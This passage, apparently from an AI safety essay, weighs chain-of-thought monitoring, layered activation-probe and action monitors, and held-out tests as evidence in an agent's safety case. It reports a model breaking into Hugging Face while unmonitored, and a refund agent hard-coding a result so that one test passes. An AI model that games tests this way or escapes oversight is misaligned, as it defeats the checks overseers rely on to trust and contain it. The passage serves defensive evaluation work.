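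The rule is also hard to enforce on customers. A host could withhold the CoTs from them during training, but they would then find it much harder to debug their models, and some would move to another host. If OpenAI and Anthropic can both break the rule by accident, a host shouldn't rely only on a customer's promise to follow it. The rule is worth adopting because it takes so little effort, but it shouldn't appear in a safety case as evidence that the CoT is sound.

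### Relying on something other than the CoT

The remaining option is to make the safety case depend less on the CoT, as OpenAI already does for its own agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes successive layers of monitoring: activation probes, then a model that reviews the agent's work, then an investigating agent, and finally people. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also describes sandboxes during research and other protections at each later stage.

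Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that this monitoring, which runs classifiers on the activations at every token, adds about 20% to OpenAI's computing. At that rate, a bank that spends $10,000 a month running its agent would pay another $2,000. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, which may be soon enough to investigate an intrusion but is too slow to stop a payment. Classifiers trained on the original model would also need checking after each fine-tune. Monitoring helps only if it is turned on, and OpenAI wasn't running it on the model that broke into Hugging Face, an AI hosting platform, because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

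Monitoring actions is simpler, and an adapter doesn't change what the monitor can see. The experts UK AISI interviewed disagreed about whether action monitoring would be enough, even with measures such as blocking suspicious outputs or rolling back their effects. *Loss of Oversight* treats it as a minimum that works best when the harmful act is clearly incriminating. The refund agent's edit isn't clearly incriminating, so requiring a person to approve every edit would help less than one might hope.

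A better check is a second set of test orders that the agent never sees. Code that returns 14.20 for one particular order will fail on the others, regardless of what the agent wrote in its CoT or how the adapter changed it. Someone has to write those tests and keep them out of the agent's reach, and they will catch only the faults they cover. Most of the bad behaviour that the bank worries about has no equally simple test, so the bank will have to measure its monitor again for that behaviour.
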